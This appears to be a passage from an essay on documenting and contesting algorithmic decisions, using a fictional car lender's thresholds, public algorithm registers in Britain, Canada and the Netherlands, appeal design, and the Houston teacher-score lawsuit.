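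Even prospective disclosure may fail here, because it depends on someone recognising the harm. An odd shortcut like the ruler is easy to spot once someone looks, but a slight preference for borrowers who refinance is hard to spot. Designers can still record how they looked for unintended effects and when they will look again. Calder might commit to checking after a year how much its approved borrowers owe in total. That would catch the refinancing problem, though not a problem that leaves debts unchanged.

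### What designers should write down

Selbst and Barocas want developers to document the values and constraints behind a project, how these shaped the model, and how people use the model's output. In their credit scoring example, a lender might aim to minimise defaults, to maximise profit or to reach people whom other lenders overlook. The first aim suggests predicting likelihood of default, while the second suggests predicting expected profit per applicant. A lender with the third aim might also predict default but pay for unusual data on people with thin credit files.

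Designers should document constraints as well as values, because outsiders can mistake one for the other. Before credit scoring became popular, lenders worked with borrowers throughout a loan to make sure they repaid. A lender could do that again, but it would probably have to charge everyone more and might lose its customers to cheaper rivals. If Calder's managers rejected this option as too expensive, others could dispute their reason. But unless the documentation records the decision, an outsider can't tell whether they considered the option at all.

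The same model can also serve different policies. In Selbst and Barocas's example, one lender automatically rejects anyone with more than a 50 per cent predicted chance of default, while a credit union with a community mission sends everyone between 40 and 60 per cent to a loan officer. Documentation that covered only the model would omit this difference. Selbst and Barocas would also include in a full impact statement the options that the developers rejected, the reasons, and the predicted effects of each option, including doing nothing.

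Under a related proposal, design publicity, deployers would publish what the public needs to judge whether an algorithm's decisions are justified. This includes the goal and whom it benefits, how designers translated the goal into something measurable, and how well the system performed in tests. The translation should have its own entry because small differences in wording can matter. Suppose an airline wants to predict which customers it is losing. A customer who flew only on a free promotional ticket this year counts as lost if the definition is "brought in no revenue", but not if it also requires that she took no flights.

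The proposal's main example is a stadium whose owners want face recognition at the gates to stop terrorists. The vendor trained the software to be right as often as possible, so it would have to disclose that it treats letting in a terrorist as no worse than turning away a harmless fan. Security experts would object at once, and the disclosure is meant to provoke such objections. Deployers would also have to show that they apply the same rule to everyone and announce when retraining changes it.

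Organisations often lack such records. *Bureaucratic Silences* (2026) reports that studies have found government algorithms hard to trace, partly because documentation is fragmented and agencies disclose little voluntarily.

Suppose Calder is designing a second system, for car loans, and its managers agree to keep a record combining these proposals. The record might look like this.

| Choice | Calder's entry |
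|---|---|
| Purpose | Make a profit on car loans. Widening access to credit was not a goal. |
| Target | The borrower does not fall ninety days behind in the first two years. |
| Excluded data | Rent payments and signed work contracts, because checking them would cost $12 per application. |
| Fairness measure | Equal approval rates for reliable payers under and over 30. We did not require equal repayment rates among those approved. |
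| Relative cost of errors | $4,000 for a loan that goes bad; $1,000 in lost profit for refusing someone who would have repaid; nothing for that person's own loss. |
| Threshold | 80 per cent estimated probability of repayment. |
| Rejected alternatives | A threshold of 67 per cent; sending scores from 67 to 80 to a loan officer; continuing without a model. |
| Who decided | The head of lending chose the target and threshold on 3 March. The developer chose the data. |
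| Expected losers | About 740 reliable payers a year with scores from 67 to 80, many of them newly self-employed. |

Excluded data has its own line because an explanation of a refusal can only mention facts that the system had, so Joan's letter could not have told her that Calder ignores contracts. The dates and names let a reader ask the right person, and they make it harder to change the account afterwards. The last line is the prospective part and the one Calder is most likely to get wrong, because the 740 is estimated from the model's own scores.

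### The price of a wrongful refusal

The threshold in the table is again Calder's break-even point. Calder earns $1,000 on a car loan that the borrower repays and loses $4,000 on one that goes bad, so it gains on average only when *p*, the probability of repayment, exceeds 4,000/5,000, or 0.80. Now suppose Calder also counts $1,000 of harm to each applicant it refuses who would have repaid. Perhaps she has to turn down a job that she can't reach without a car. Refusing someone then has an expected cost of 1,000*p*, so lending is the better choice whenever:

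1,000*p* − 4,000(1 − *p*) > −1,000*p*

That simplifies to *p* > 4,000/6,000, or about 0.67.

An honest record would contain a sentence like this one:

> We set the threshold at 80 per cent because that is where we break even, and we gave no weight to the harm to refused applicants who would have repaid. Counting that harm at $1,000 per applicant would have lowered the threshold to 67 per cent.

Compare "We balance access to credit against responsible risk management", which is compatible with any threshold at all.

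Suppose 1,000 applicants a year score between 67 and 80 per cent, with an average of 74. If Calder lent to all of them, 740 would repay and earn it $740,000, while 260 would default and cost it $1,040,000. The lower threshold would cost Calder $300,000 a year, or about $405 for each of the 740 people spared a wrongful refusal. Anyone who thinks that Calder should pay this, or that a regulator should make it pay, can use these figures to argue the case.

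The $1,000 figure is debatable, since no market sets a price on being wrongly refused. At $500 the threshold would be 73 per cent, and at $2,000 it would be 57 per cent. Calder could look for evidence, for example by asking refused applicants what they paid for credit elsewhere, but it would still have to decide which losses to count. Publishing the results for several values would be more honest than defending one.

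Readers can also run the calculation backwards. If *L* is the loss on a bad loan, *G* the gain on a good one and *H* the harm that the lender counts for each wrongful refusal, then:

threshold = *L* / (*L* + *G* + *H*)

If a lender with Calder's costs announced a threshold of 75 per cent, a reader could solve for *H* and find that the lender was acting as if a wrongful refusal did $333 of harm. This is a precise form of prospective value transparency, because it shows what values would justify the threshold, whatever the managers say about their motives. However, it requires the lender to publish its costs, which many lenders would rather not do.

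### Whether the stated reasons are the real ones

Approving a loan can also harm the applicant, because a borrower who defaults may lose the car and damage her credit file. If Calder counted $4,000 of harm to each defaulting borrower, as well as the $1,000 for each wrongful refusal, the threshold would again be 80 per cent (8,000/10,000). So a lender that cares only about money can set the same threshold as one that also weighs the harm to wrongly refused applicants and to borrowers who default.

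If a journalist criticised the threshold, a spokesperson could say that Calder had set it to protect customers from ruinous debt, and nobody could use the model to show that she was wrong. Sterkenburg, again following Ward, distinguishes the reasons that move a person to act from the reasons that would justify the act. The example is a politician who owns nursing homes and votes for more generous health benefits for the elderly because he wants the money, but talks about unequal care. Unequal care is also a real reason to vote for the benefits, but it isn't what moved him.

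Calder's reason for setting the threshold at 80 per cent helps to predict what it will do next, although it doesn't affect whether protecting borrowers justifies that threshold. Suppose Calder raises its interest rates until a good loan earns $2,000. Its break-even point falls to 4,000/6,000, or 67 per cent. If Calder cares only about money, it will then start lending to the same people it claimed to be protecting.

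A record written at the time offers some defence against this. Selbst and Barocas imagine a lawsuit against a lender whose model uses social media data and rejects Black applicants more often. When the plaintiffs' lawyer asks why such data should bear on credit, the engineer can only point to a correlation in the data. She might make up an explanation, such as that people tend to befriend others with similar credit, while knowing that it may have little to do with how the model works. Documentation might instead show that her team had tested the model with and without the social media data and found that including it reduced the racial gap.

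A dated test result is harder to make up than a motive. But designers who expect critics to read the record can still write it for that audience and omit embarrassing alternatives that they discussed in meetings without minutes. So I would trust entries that someone can check, such as the costs and the rejected thresholds, much more than any statement of purpose.

### Whether disclosure helps people cheat

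A record like Calder's gives applicants little help in gaming the system, although deployers often cite gaming as the reason they can't disclose more. Selbst and Barocas point out that designers can document their choices without publishing the model. An applicant who knows that the threshold is 80 per cent and a default costs $4,000 still doesn't know what to enter on the form to raise her score. Knowing that Calder ignores work contracts can't help her cheat either, because a forged contract would have no effect.

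The worry is stronger when a system looks for wrongdoing. If a benefits agency published that its fraud model mostly selects self-employed people for investigation, dishonest claimants with ordinary jobs would learn that they were fairly safe. The agency could withhold that detail and still publish the model's purpose, its target and how many innocent people the agency expects to investigate.

Companies may also want to keep their strategy from competitors. Selbst and Barocas would accept private documents that become available after a trigger such as a lawsuit. This could help a court or a regulator, but it would do little for Joan, who would have to sue before she could find out whether she had grounds to. By the standard of openness, a record that only officials can read makes the lender accountable to officials but not to applicants.

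### Publishing a value does not justify it

Calder's policy could be wrong even if its record were complete and accurate. Selbst and Barocas describe a predatory lender that uses an ordinary prediction of default to find people in underserved communities who will accept higher interest rates than their risk warrants. The lender could document every choice truthfully, and the practice would still be clearly wrong to someone who had never looked at the model.

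Supporters of design publicity accept this limit. They expect deployers to state the relevant choices so that others can challenge them and get them changed, but not to offer a final or fully persuasive justification. A city council can make an agency revise its threshold, whereas Calder's rejected applicants can only complain or try to borrow elsewhere.

A more ambitious claim in the proposal is that if the design is justified and the deployer applies it consistently, every resulting decision is procedurally justified, including the mistaken ones. The argument is that perfect prediction is impossible and that fair institutions can produce individual results nobody would have chosen. On this view, an applicant who accepts the system but asks for an exception is asking for inconsistency. The supporting example is a hospital that allocates scarce treatment by lottery. The person in charge recognises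 the head physician's son and gives him the treatment outside the lottery. This is plainly unfair, and if everyone could have such an exception, there would be no lottery.

I think this is right about the physician's son but wrong about Joan. The son can point only to who his father is. Joan's work contract bears directly on whether she will repay, and Calder never asked to see it. A lender that let every applicant submit evidence of that kind would treat them all alike and make decisions that better served its purpose. It would have to pay people to read the evidence, and the exceptions would not be perfectly even, because some applicants would be better than others at assembling it. But designers can weigh these drawbacks, as they weigh the cost of a default. If Calder allowed such exceptions, its record would also state which facts can overturn a score and who has the authority to act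 on them.

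## What public registers and impact assessments disclose

Calder's managers could write down all their choices and keep the record private. Some governments want public bodies to publish a similar record for the systems they use. In Britain, officials fill in a form called the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard for each tool, and the government posts it on a central website. Canadian departments complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a questionnaire that produces a risk score. The Netherlands has a national algorithm register. All three are for public bodies, so they don't require a private lender like Calder to file anything.

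### Who has to publish in Britain

The British government introduced its algorithmic transparency standard in November 2021 and made it mandatory for departments in February 2024. Its *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) Mandatory Scope and Exemptions Policy* (2024) extends the duty to other central bodies that serve the public directly, such as HM Land Registry. Publishing records is optional for local councils and for police forces, which are operationally independent of government. According to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Response* to a freedom-of-information request, the police had submitted two records by the time of the reply.

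A body covered by the mandate needs a record for any tool that deals directly with the public or significantly influences decisions affecting them. A tool that only scores or sorts cases can count, even if an official makes the final decision. Coverage depends on how officials use the software. A text recognition program doesn't need a record if it digitises an archive, but it does if it reads paper application forms, because it might misread some people's handwriting and affect whether they succeed. The duty starts when a tool is being piloted.

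The mandate is government policy, not law. According to Parallel Parliament's *Government Departments* (2026), Ian Murray, a minister in the science department, told Parliament in February 2026 that a team must commit to publishing a record before it gets money for a tool. The instructions to departments are less strict. According to the UK government's *Publish a record of algorithmic tools using the ATRS* (2025), only teams whose spending requests have a high risk rating or need close control must explain how they are complying, and answering "no" does not lead to automatic rejection. Because the controls apply to new spending, central government also has little power over tools that departments already own.

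Managers at the body that uses the tool approve the record, and a central team comments on drafts before uploading them. The UK government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* (2023), the guidance for people filling in the form, estimates that writing a record takes three to five hours once the information has been gathered. It also suggests getting approval from the communications team, since a record may attract press attention. This process can catch unclear writing and missing answers, but it is much less likely to catch a confident, wrong statement about the tool, because nobody involved has the job of testing the tool independently.

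### A specimen record

The form has two tiers. The first is a short description for the general public. The second, for journalists, campaigners and other officials, covers who is responsible for the tool, why they chose it, how people review its output, how to appeal, what data it uses and what could go wrong.

The guidance includes a completed example of the form for a fictional council that uses software to allocate about 3,000 secondary school places a year. The example shows the level of detail the government expects, but it predates the fourth version of the form, released in May 2025, which has clearer prompts and a reorganised data section. The table compares the example with the main entries in Calder's record.

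| Entry | What the specimen contains | Why anything is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Save staff time and apply the admissions criteria accurately and fairly | Nothing important is missing |
| Target | An ordered set of objectives covering parents' preferences, travel time and siblings | The council gives no reason for the order |
| Cost of errors | Nothing | The form has no field for it |
| Rejected alternatives | Keeping the old spreadsheets, with a reason; other options mentioned but not described | The form has a field, and the council answered it vaguely |
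| Expected losers | Nothing | The form has no field for them, though they could go under risks |

The specimen comes closest to stating a value choice in its technical description of the model, where the objectives include "maximisation of preferred choices; minimisation of total time spent travelling to school". Minimising the total can leave one child with a much longer journey than the others, which a parent could easily miss. Suppose the council can place three children in two ways that satisfy their preferences equally well. In the first plan they travel for 10, 10 and 70 minutes, and in the second they each travel for 32. The totals are 90 and 96 minutes, so the model selects the first plan, and one child travels for more than an hour to save the other two 22 minutes each. The specimen doesn't give a reason for accepting this, though a council might have good ones.

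The fairness entry has a similar gap. The council checks whether children's chances of getting a preferred school are independent of their sex and religion, and reconfigures the model if its parity score falls below 0.85. The specimen lists disability as a sensitive attribute, but the council sets no parity requirement for it. The council doesn't explain why it left disability out or why it chose 0.85.

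The council reports that the software saves four weeks' work for five full-time employees. At 37 hours a week, that is 740 hours, or about a quarter of an hour per child. There is no corresponding figure for children whom the software sends to the wrong school. The council could estimate one, because it already counts how often staff override the software and how often appeals succeed.

The entry on appeals is more candid. It warns parents that an appeal is likely to succeed only if they can show that the council misapplied its admissions criteria. A child whose circumstances the criteria don't cover is therefore in the same position as Joan, but the child's parents would know before appealing that they had little chance.

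Adding two fields to the form would make it harder to leave out the consequences of errors and who is expected to lose out. It would do little to get the alternatives disclosed. The specimen mentions "a range of technical options" that the council discussed with schools and parents' groups, but doesn't name the options, and officials can answer any new question just as vaguely.

### Canada's score and the Dutch register

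Canada's questionnaire affects how a department may use its system. Under the federal Directive on Automated Decision-Making, in force since 2019, a department must complete it before putting a system into production, and must publish the results. The project team answers questions such as how vulnerable the affected people are, how long the effects of a decision last and whether officials can reverse the decision. Riskier answers earn more points. The total, as a percentage of the maximum, puts the system in one of four levels, divided at 25, 50 and 75 per cent.

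In a second set of questions, the team describes its own safeguards, such as consulting outsiders and testing the data for bias. If its answers earn at least 80 per cent of the available points, it gets a 15 per cent deduction from its risk score. That is enough to move a system that starts at 52 per cent from level III, where a person must make the final decision, to level II, where the system can make it alone.

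Unlike the British form, the Canadian questionnaire asks about trade-offs between clients' interests and the programme's objectives, which comes close to asking directly for a value choice. However, the team answers in free text that doesn't affect the score, so a department that writes one bland sentence ends up at the same level as one that describes whom it expects to harm. The points also depend on value judgements, because somebody decided how much an irreversible decision should add to the total compared with a vulnerable clientele. Presenting the result as a percentage can make that judgement look like a measurement.

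When the Dutch national register opened in December 2022, organisations had no general legal duty to use it. Each organisation writes its own entries, which have fields for the algorithm's purpose and impact, human intervention, risk management, legal basis, data and technical operation. Entries also have a considerations field, where the organisation weighs the advantages and disadvantages of using the algorithm and explains why its use is justified. Of the three instruments, the register comes closest to requiring a justification as well as a description.

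But the field concerns whether to use the algorithm at all, and an organisation can fill it in without mentioning the choices built into the algorithm. Suppose a Dutch city uses a model to select benefit claims for investigation. It could truthfully write that the model saves staff time, that it sometimes selects honest claimants, and that an official reviews every case. A claimant still wouldn't know how many honest people the city was prepared to investigate for each fraud it found, unless the field required the city to give that number.

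### How complete the British register is

The British register grew slowly at first. Computer Weekly reports that it held seven records in March 2024. In a survey published that month by the National Audit Office, which audits government spending, only eight of 32 bodies described themselves as always or usually compliant. By January 2025 the register held 33 records. The Public Accounts Committee's *Use of AI in Government* (2025) concluded that slow progress on transparency was jeopardising public trust, and the committee asked the science department to report on compliance within six months.

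Publication then sped up. The total had reached 59 by early May, according to the Government Digital Service's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025), and 125 by April 2026, according to *Designing transparency for government AI*, an article on the OECD's AI policy website. The article also reports that the government kept a promise to publish records by the end of 2025 for every tool that departments had identified as falling within the mandate.

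This is real progress, but the register may still be incomplete. The promise covered only tools identified as of March 2025 and left out the public bodies attached to departments. It also depended on departments recognising their own tools. If a department has 40 tools that need records but its staff identify only 25, it can keep the promise by publishing 25 records, and nothing on the website will show that 15 are missing.

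Outsiders cannot easily check for such gaps, because the government has no full list to compare the register with. Murray acknowledged in the same parliamentary answer that no single reporting mechanism counts every AI tool in use. Researchers had the same problem with New York's hiring audits.

The number of records is also a poor guide to how much the public has learned about decisions that affect individuals. One record describes the Met Office's weather-forecasting supercomputer, and another describes a tool that helps inspectors choose which vehicle-testing garages to visit. The register's front page, the UK government's *Find out how algorithmic tools are used in public organisations*, lists a question-and-answer tool for benefits staff alongside tools that assess people's risk of reoffending. Each counts as one record, though an error in a reoffending assessment could matter far more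 to the person concerned.

Outsiders can also build registers. *Algorithmic Transparency in the Public Sector* (Arriagada and Garrido, 2024) presents case studies of registers in Britain, the European Union and Chile. The Chilean register carries the name of Arriagada and Garrido's own university, Universidad Adolfo Ibáñez. A companion GPAI report of the same title (2024) also covers repositories run by civil society groups and private organisations. An independent compiler can list a tool that an agency would rather not mention, but will usually know less than the agency about why its designers rejected an alternative, so independent registers help more with missing records than with vague ones.

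### Exemptions and late publication

British officials decide what to leave out of a record by considering what they would release under a freedom-of-information request. They publish the whole record if they would release all of it, and can remove or generalize any details they would black out. If they withhold an entire field, the scope policy recommends marking it as exempt and giving the reason, so readers know that something is missing. If officials could not confirm in response to a request that a tool exists, they publish no record, and readers cannot tell that anything was left out. The government expects such cases to be rare.

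Departments are likely to use the exemption for commercial secrecy more often, since outside suppliers build many of the tools. The UK government warns them that using it too broadly would defeat the purpose of the policy. It wants departments to tell suppliers about the transparency requirements when they invite bids. That seems sensible, because a department has much less bargaining power once it depends on a supplier's software.

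A public body can cite its plan to publish information as a reason to withhold it. When someone asked the Department for Work and Pensions about the AI tools it intended to put on the register, the department refused to release the requested information that it held. It relied on section 22 of the Freedom of Information Act, which exempts material that a public body already plans to publish. In September 2025 the Information Commissioner ruled that the department was not entitled to rely on that exemption, although a small amount of the material was covered by a separate exemption for information the requester could reasonably get elsewhere (ICO, *Department for Work and Pensions (DWP)*, 2025).

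According to the ICO's full decision, the department had also cited the register's exemptions policy in its defence. This argument was close to circular, because under the policy officials keep out of the register whatever they could refuse to release on request, while the department was refusing to release material because it was meant for the register. The policy lists section 22 among the exemptions that have no bearing on what goes into a record, which suggests its drafters saw the problem. If the Commissioner had accepted the department's argument, the public could have had less access to material meant for an unfinished record than to material the department had no plan to publish.

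### Who uses the records

Few people who are refused a benefit are likely to search a government website for the technical description of a model. The Open Government Partnership reports that when the British government consulted members of the public while developing the standard, they said they might not look for such information themselves but liked the idea that it was available. They wanted specialists to be able to scrutinise it on their behalf.

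The best argument for public registers is that they tell people which tools exist, so people don't have to guess before requesting information. This holds even if few people read them. A defence solicitor who sees an entry on reoffending tools learns who runs them, and can ask whether one of them scored her client and request the documents behind it. A journalist can compare the same kind of tool in two departments. The solicitor would still need her client's own file, because a register entry describes a tool, not the people it has scored.

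Completing a record may also help officials. The UK government recommends doing so even when none of it can be public, on the grounds that it makes a team think through risks and responsibilities. A team that has to fill in the field for alternatives, for example, may notice that it never considered any. But this can help only if the team starts the form while it can still change the design. If it waits until the week before launch, it is more likely to look for reasons to support what it has already built.

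There is little evidence that specialists use the records in this way. The clearest British examples involve people using gaps in the register. The Public Accounts Committee used the low number of records to press the science department, and the person who complained to the Commissioner about the benefits department was asking about records that had not yet been published. Neither example shows that the contents of a published record helped anyone correct a decision.

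A full record would be most valuable for tools like the benefits department's model for detecting fraud in Universal Credit, Britain's main working-age benefit. Five years after the model's launch, Trendall (2026), in *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?*, was still investigating disclosures about how it worked and what it saved. The chair of the Public Accounts Committee told him the case showed why departments need to be open about machine learning if they want the public to trust it.

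In May 2025 the Government Digital Service said it would spend part of the following year assessing whether existing records achieve what the government originally intended. *Designing transparency for government AI* describes research on how public-sector teams go about producing records. That research may well lead to a better form, but finding out whether the records help anyone would mean studying the solicitors, journalists and claimants who try to use them.

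## How an appeal works, from notice to remedy

Joan has to appeal to get a loan from Calder, because even a complete public record of its scoring model would not reverse her refusal. She must first learn that Calder has refused her and that she can object. She must also find out why she was refused, see the data, and submit her case. Someone then has to review the case, decide whether the refusal was wrong, and provide a remedy if it was. Lyons, Velloso and Miller (2021), in *Conceptualising Contestability*, found a similar sequence in 65 responses to an Australian government consultation on AI ethics. Most respondents had in mind the procedures people already use to challenge human decisions.

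Joan can fail at any of these seven stages. If 80 per cent of people with a good case got through each one, only 21 per cent would get a remedy. Stewart (2026), in *Beyond Explanation*, describes five ways a challenge can break down. The person may get no reasons, get reasons she can't test, or have evidence but nowhere to take it. If she reaches a reviewer, the reviewer may have no standards to apply, or she may win and find that nothing changes. Stewart thinks research and regulation have focused on the lack of reasons and neglected the rest.

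### Notice and reasons

Calder has to tell Joan that it has refused her, that software shaped the decision, and how and by when she can appeal. Lyons and colleagues cite findings by the AI Now Institute, a research centre, that American states had failed to tell people about automated decisions or how to appeal them. *Designing for Contestation*, an earlier paper by Lyons, Velloso and Miller (2019), describes Sarah Myers West's survey of social media users, in which some said they hadn't appealed against the removal of their posts because they didn't know how or expected no reply.

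Joan also needs reasons she can answer. In Australia, someone who challenges a government decision can often request a statement of the facts the official found, the evidence for them, and the reasons for the decision. A statement for Joan might say that she has been in her job for four months, that this figure came from her application form, and that Calder's past borrowers who had been in their jobs for only a short time defaulted more often. She could then see that the fact is right and that she has to dispute the inference drawn from it.

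Many technical explanations are less useful. *Identifying Algorithmic Decision Subjects' Needs for Meaningful Contestability* (Yurrita, Verma and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 21 people who had rented out their homes to holidaymakers. The scenario came from a system that Amsterdam had designed, but not yet used, to score reports of illegal rentals. Each person read a mock letter warning of a penalty of up to €21,750, then a sheet listing factors that had raised the score, such as the street code (+3.87) and an anonymous report (+2.5).

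All of them first wanted to know why the city had flagged them, but the list didn't include the reason. "Tell me the things I have actually missed," one said. Many also wanted to see the policy behind the decision so they could check whether they had broken it. People who knew little about AI were mostly uninterested in how the model worked, because they didn't know how to use that information in an appeal. Those who had worked on AI fairness wanted to question the choice of data and how developers had built the system.

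This suggests that a lender should start with the reason and the rule, and offer technical detail to anyone who asks. However, the interviewees all had degrees and were imagining an accusation rather than facing one. A few said they would not have read the information sheet if the interview had not required it.

### Evidence and submission

To check the decision, Joan needs to see the data Calder used about her, her score of 81 and the threshold of 85. Stewart examined 168 legal and regulatory cases about algorithmic decisions to see how much this access matters. Among the cases that had ended, challengers succeeded in 101 of the 109 where they had obtained some evidence about the system, but in only one of the 11 where they had not.

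The gap probably exaggerates the effect of access. Stewart coded all the cases alone, and in borderline ones counted challengers as having partial access if they could make a specific, testable claim about the system. People with strong cases can do that more easily, so the category partly measures case strength. Another 17 cases without access were still in progress. Stewart accepts that the figures do not show that access causes success.

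Stewart proposes a right to rerun a decision with different inputs, without seeing the model itself. This can show how the model uses its inputs, but not how much a missing fact should matter. Joan, for example, could change her tenure from four months to fourteen, see her score pass 85, and prove that she was denied the loan because of her short tenure. But she could not test the effect of her work contract, because the system has no input for it.

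Joan then needs a way to submit the contract. An online form that only lets her correct her existing answers wouldn't help, and neither would a deadline that passes before she can get a copy from her client. Many of Yurrita and colleagues' interviewees wanted help from a third party with legal and technical knowledge, who could ask questions for them and would know about similar cases. That would make the contest more equal, but Joan would have to trust another expert. Pamuk warns that explanations meant to empower people can also leave them dependent on experts.

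### Four grounds of appeal

What Joan should submit, and whether it can succeed, depends on what she thinks went wrong.

| Ground | How it could arise at Calder | Can a reviewer who must follow the rule accept it? |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong data | Joan's credit file includes someone else's missed payments | Yes, by correcting the file and scoring her again |
| Misapplied rule | Joan scored 86, but the software used an old threshold of 90 | Yes, by using the current threshold |
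| Ignored circumstances | Joan has eighteen months of work under contract, and the form has no box for it | No, unless the rule allows exceptions |
| Unjustifiable rule | The threshold gives no weight to the losses of people who would have repaid | No |

Wrong data and misapplied rules are mistakes by Calder's own standards, so a reviewer can fix them without questioning the policy. Joan's complaint is about ignored circumstances, so the reviewer has to ask what the threshold is for.

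Suppose a loan officer reads the contract and estimates Joan's probability of repayment at 95 per cent instead of 81. Calder's expected gain from lending to her is then 300 × 0.95 − 1,700 × 0.05, or $200. Approving her would break the rule as written but serve the managers' purpose in making it. To argue this, Joan has to know that purpose. Bayamlıoğlu (2018) similarly argues in *Contesting Automated Decisions* that people who challenge a decision need to know the norms behind it, its context and who is accountable, and that disclosing the algorithm would not tell them enough.

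If Joan argues instead that 85 per cent is too high, her complaint should go to the managers, or to a regulator or court with power over them. If the officer agreed and approved her at 81, he would owe the same treatment to everyone else with that score. He would be changing Calder's policy one applicant at a time, and only for those who appealed. Calder could at least tell applicants where to send this complaint, instead of having loan officers reject it repeatedly.

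### Human review and approval by habit

Calder could give Joan's file to an officer who looks at the score, checks that the software ran properly and confirms the refusal. A person would have handled the appeal without reconsidering the decision.

For a real review, the officer needs the authority to approve the loan, not just to recommend it to the manager who set the threshold. She also needs evidence that the model didn't use, because without it she has little basis for reaching a different answer. With the contract, for example, she can phone the client who signed it.

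The officer reviewing Joan's appeal must also be free to depart from the score without harming her own career. Her managers will see if she approves Joan and Joan defaults, but they will never find out if she wrongly refuses Joan again. If they judge her by the mistakes they can see, she will soon learn to confirm refusals.

A lender's values affect how much time its reviewers get for each appeal. Suppose a careful review costs $40 and each successful appeal is worth $200 to Calder, as Joan's would be. Reviews then pay for themselves only if more than one appeal in five succeeds. If the managers also counted a $200 loss to each applicant who would have repaid, a successful appeal would be worth $390 on average, and a success rate of just over 10 per cent would be enough.

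Even a reviewer with all these advantages may defer to the computer, which psychologists call automation bias. In a 1999 experiment by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, people monitoring simulated flight instruments missed more events when they had a reliable but imperfect automated aid than when they had none. Some followed its wrong advice even though accurate instruments contradicted it. Reviewing an appeal differs somewhat because Joan has already pointed to a possible mistake. But a reviewer who trusts the score too much is also likely to be sceptical of anyone who challenges it.

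Yurrita and colleagues suggest countering this with techniques such as cognitive forcing functions, which make people think before they accept a computer's advice. Calder could hide the score until the officer has read the contract and written down her own estimate. It could also slip files with known mistakes into her work and count how many she catches. That count would be more informative than her reversal rate, because an officer who overturns only 2 per cent of refusals may be upholding the rest out of habit, or most of the refusals may be right.

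In the Australian consultation, National Australia Bank argued that human review can introduce bias and that a second reviewer might not reach the same result. The objection is fair because two officers could easily disagree about Joan's contract. Calder could limit the problem by publishing what counts as good evidence and having two officers independently review the same sample of appeals.

### Decision, remedy and correction

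When the officer decides, she should tell Joan how she treated the contract. If the letter only confirmed the refusal, Joan could not tell whether the officer had not read the contract, had found it unconvincing or had decided that she was not allowed to consider it. Joan would need to know which before taking her case further.

The remedy depends on the reviewer's powers. Australian law distinguishes merits review, in which the reviewer can make a fresh decision, from judicial review, in which a court considers only whether the process was lawful (Lyons et al., 2019). If the process was unlawful, the court can send the case back to the original decision-maker. Calder could then score the same form with the same model and refuse Joan again.

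A new decision may also come too late. If Joan has meanwhile borrowed elsewhere and paid $240 more in interest, approval does not give her the money back. Several respondents to the Australian consultation wanted compensation to be available for this reason. If the mistake was in her credit file, Calder's approval will not help her with other lenders until the credit bureau corrects its record.

The last stage, correction of the system, helps people other than Joan. If the officer approves her loan and nobody records why, the next newly self-employed applicant will get the same refusal letter. If officers accept 45 appeals in a year because of work contracts, managers have good reason to add a box for those contracts to the form. They should also look for wrongly refused applicants who did not appeal. If only one in ten appealed, the 45 successes represent about 450 wrongful refusals. Lawfare's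 *Challenging the Machine* argues that finding systemic errors through individual challenges can save a government money in the long run. Loans approved on appeal also benefit a lender by producing repayment records for some of the people the model would have refused.

### Houston's secret scores

Teachers in Houston had stronger formal rights than most loan applicants, but secrecy kept them from using those rights effectively. From 2011 to 2015, the city's school district rated teachers partly by a value-added score, an estimate of how much they had improved their students' test results compared with the state average. A private company, SAS, calculated the scores. In 2012, the district made low scores grounds for not renewing a contract and set a goal of keeping no more than 15 per cent of the teachers it rated ineffective.

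The district sorted teachers into five categories by dividing each score by its standard error, a measure of the score's uncertainty. A result below −2 put a teacher in the lowest category. With a standard error of 2 points, for example, a score of −3.98 gave −1.99 and a score of −4.02 gave −2.01, so a difference of 0.04 points could threaten a teacher's job.

Under Texas law, a teacher facing dismissal could bring a representative, cross-examine witnesses, present evidence to a hearing examiner and address the school board. But she could not check her score, because SAS kept its software secret even from the district, which did not verify the results. The teachers' expert could not reproduce the results despite having far more access than any teacher would get. The district also told teachers that it could not recalculate one person's score alone. It would have to pay SAS to rerun the whole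 analysis, which might change everyone else's score.

The teachers' union and individual teachers sued. The US District Court for the Southern District of Texas' *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017) relied on an earlier case about air traffic controllers who had lost their jobs over drug tests. The controllers could question the laboratory's director but could not retest the samples, and an appeals court ruled that this was unfair. The judge thought the teachers' position was worse in one respect, because experts were still debating whether value-added scores measured good teaching at all.

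The district replied that a score was only one factor and that a hearing officer might ignore it. The judge wrote that "it beggars belief" that an officer would or could freely disregard the score that the district itself used to identify ineffective teachers. The union's president identified twelve members whose contracts the district had sought to end because of low scores. All twelve resigned, retired or moved to other posts without termination proceedings, so the number of lost hearings would be a poor measure of the harm.

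The judge only refused to dismiss the procedural claim before trial, though some later accounts describe the opinion as a ruling that the district had violated the constitution. He rejected the claim that the scores had no rational connection to the district's goals, because the constitution lets governments use "blunt tools". Education Week (2017) reports that the teachers objected to the rule partly because it put those who taught English learners or high achievers at a disadvantage. The court was therefore open to the argument that teachers could not check for wrong data or a misapplied rule, but not to the argument that the rule was bad.

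The case ended in a settlement. According to *Federal Suit Settlement*, from the teachers' union AFT, the district agreed not to dismiss teachers over value-added scores that they could not independently test or challenge. It also agreed to set up a panel that included teachers to discuss how it evaluated them. There, teachers could object to the rule on grounds that the court had rejected.

### How to design an appeal

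Kaminski and Urban (2021), in *The Right to Contest AI*, argue that Americans should have an individual right to contest AI decisions, alongside regulation of the systems themselves. They classify designs for an appeal process along two axes, which *Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice* (2025) explains. The first axis is how much of the process is fixed in advance. A contestation rule spells out details such as deadlines beforehand, while a contestation standard states only that people may contest and leaves the details for later. The second axis is whether the design provides only a procedure or also specifies the grounds for a challenge.

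The standard "You may ask us to reconsider" provides only a procedure, and Calder could satisfy it with almost no effort. Calder could instead promise to answer within 14 days and to approve anyone who scores at least 75 and has signed contracts for the next year's work. Joan would get her loan under that rule, but someone whose pension starts next month would not, because the drafters did not anticipate her case. A sensible compromise is to specify the deadlines and the obvious exceptions in advance, and also let reviewers accept other evidence.

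Respondents to the Australian consultation disagreed about who should review decisions. An internal reviewer has the file and can reverse the decision quickly, but works for the people who made the rule, as in Houston's case. An ombudsman or court is more independent, but court is slow and expensive. For private companies, the Law Council of Australia suggested an internal process followed by an independent regulator. This would suit Joan if the regulator could consider her contract and not just whether Calder had followed its own procedures. Adobe pointed out that even internal review could be a burden for small businesses.

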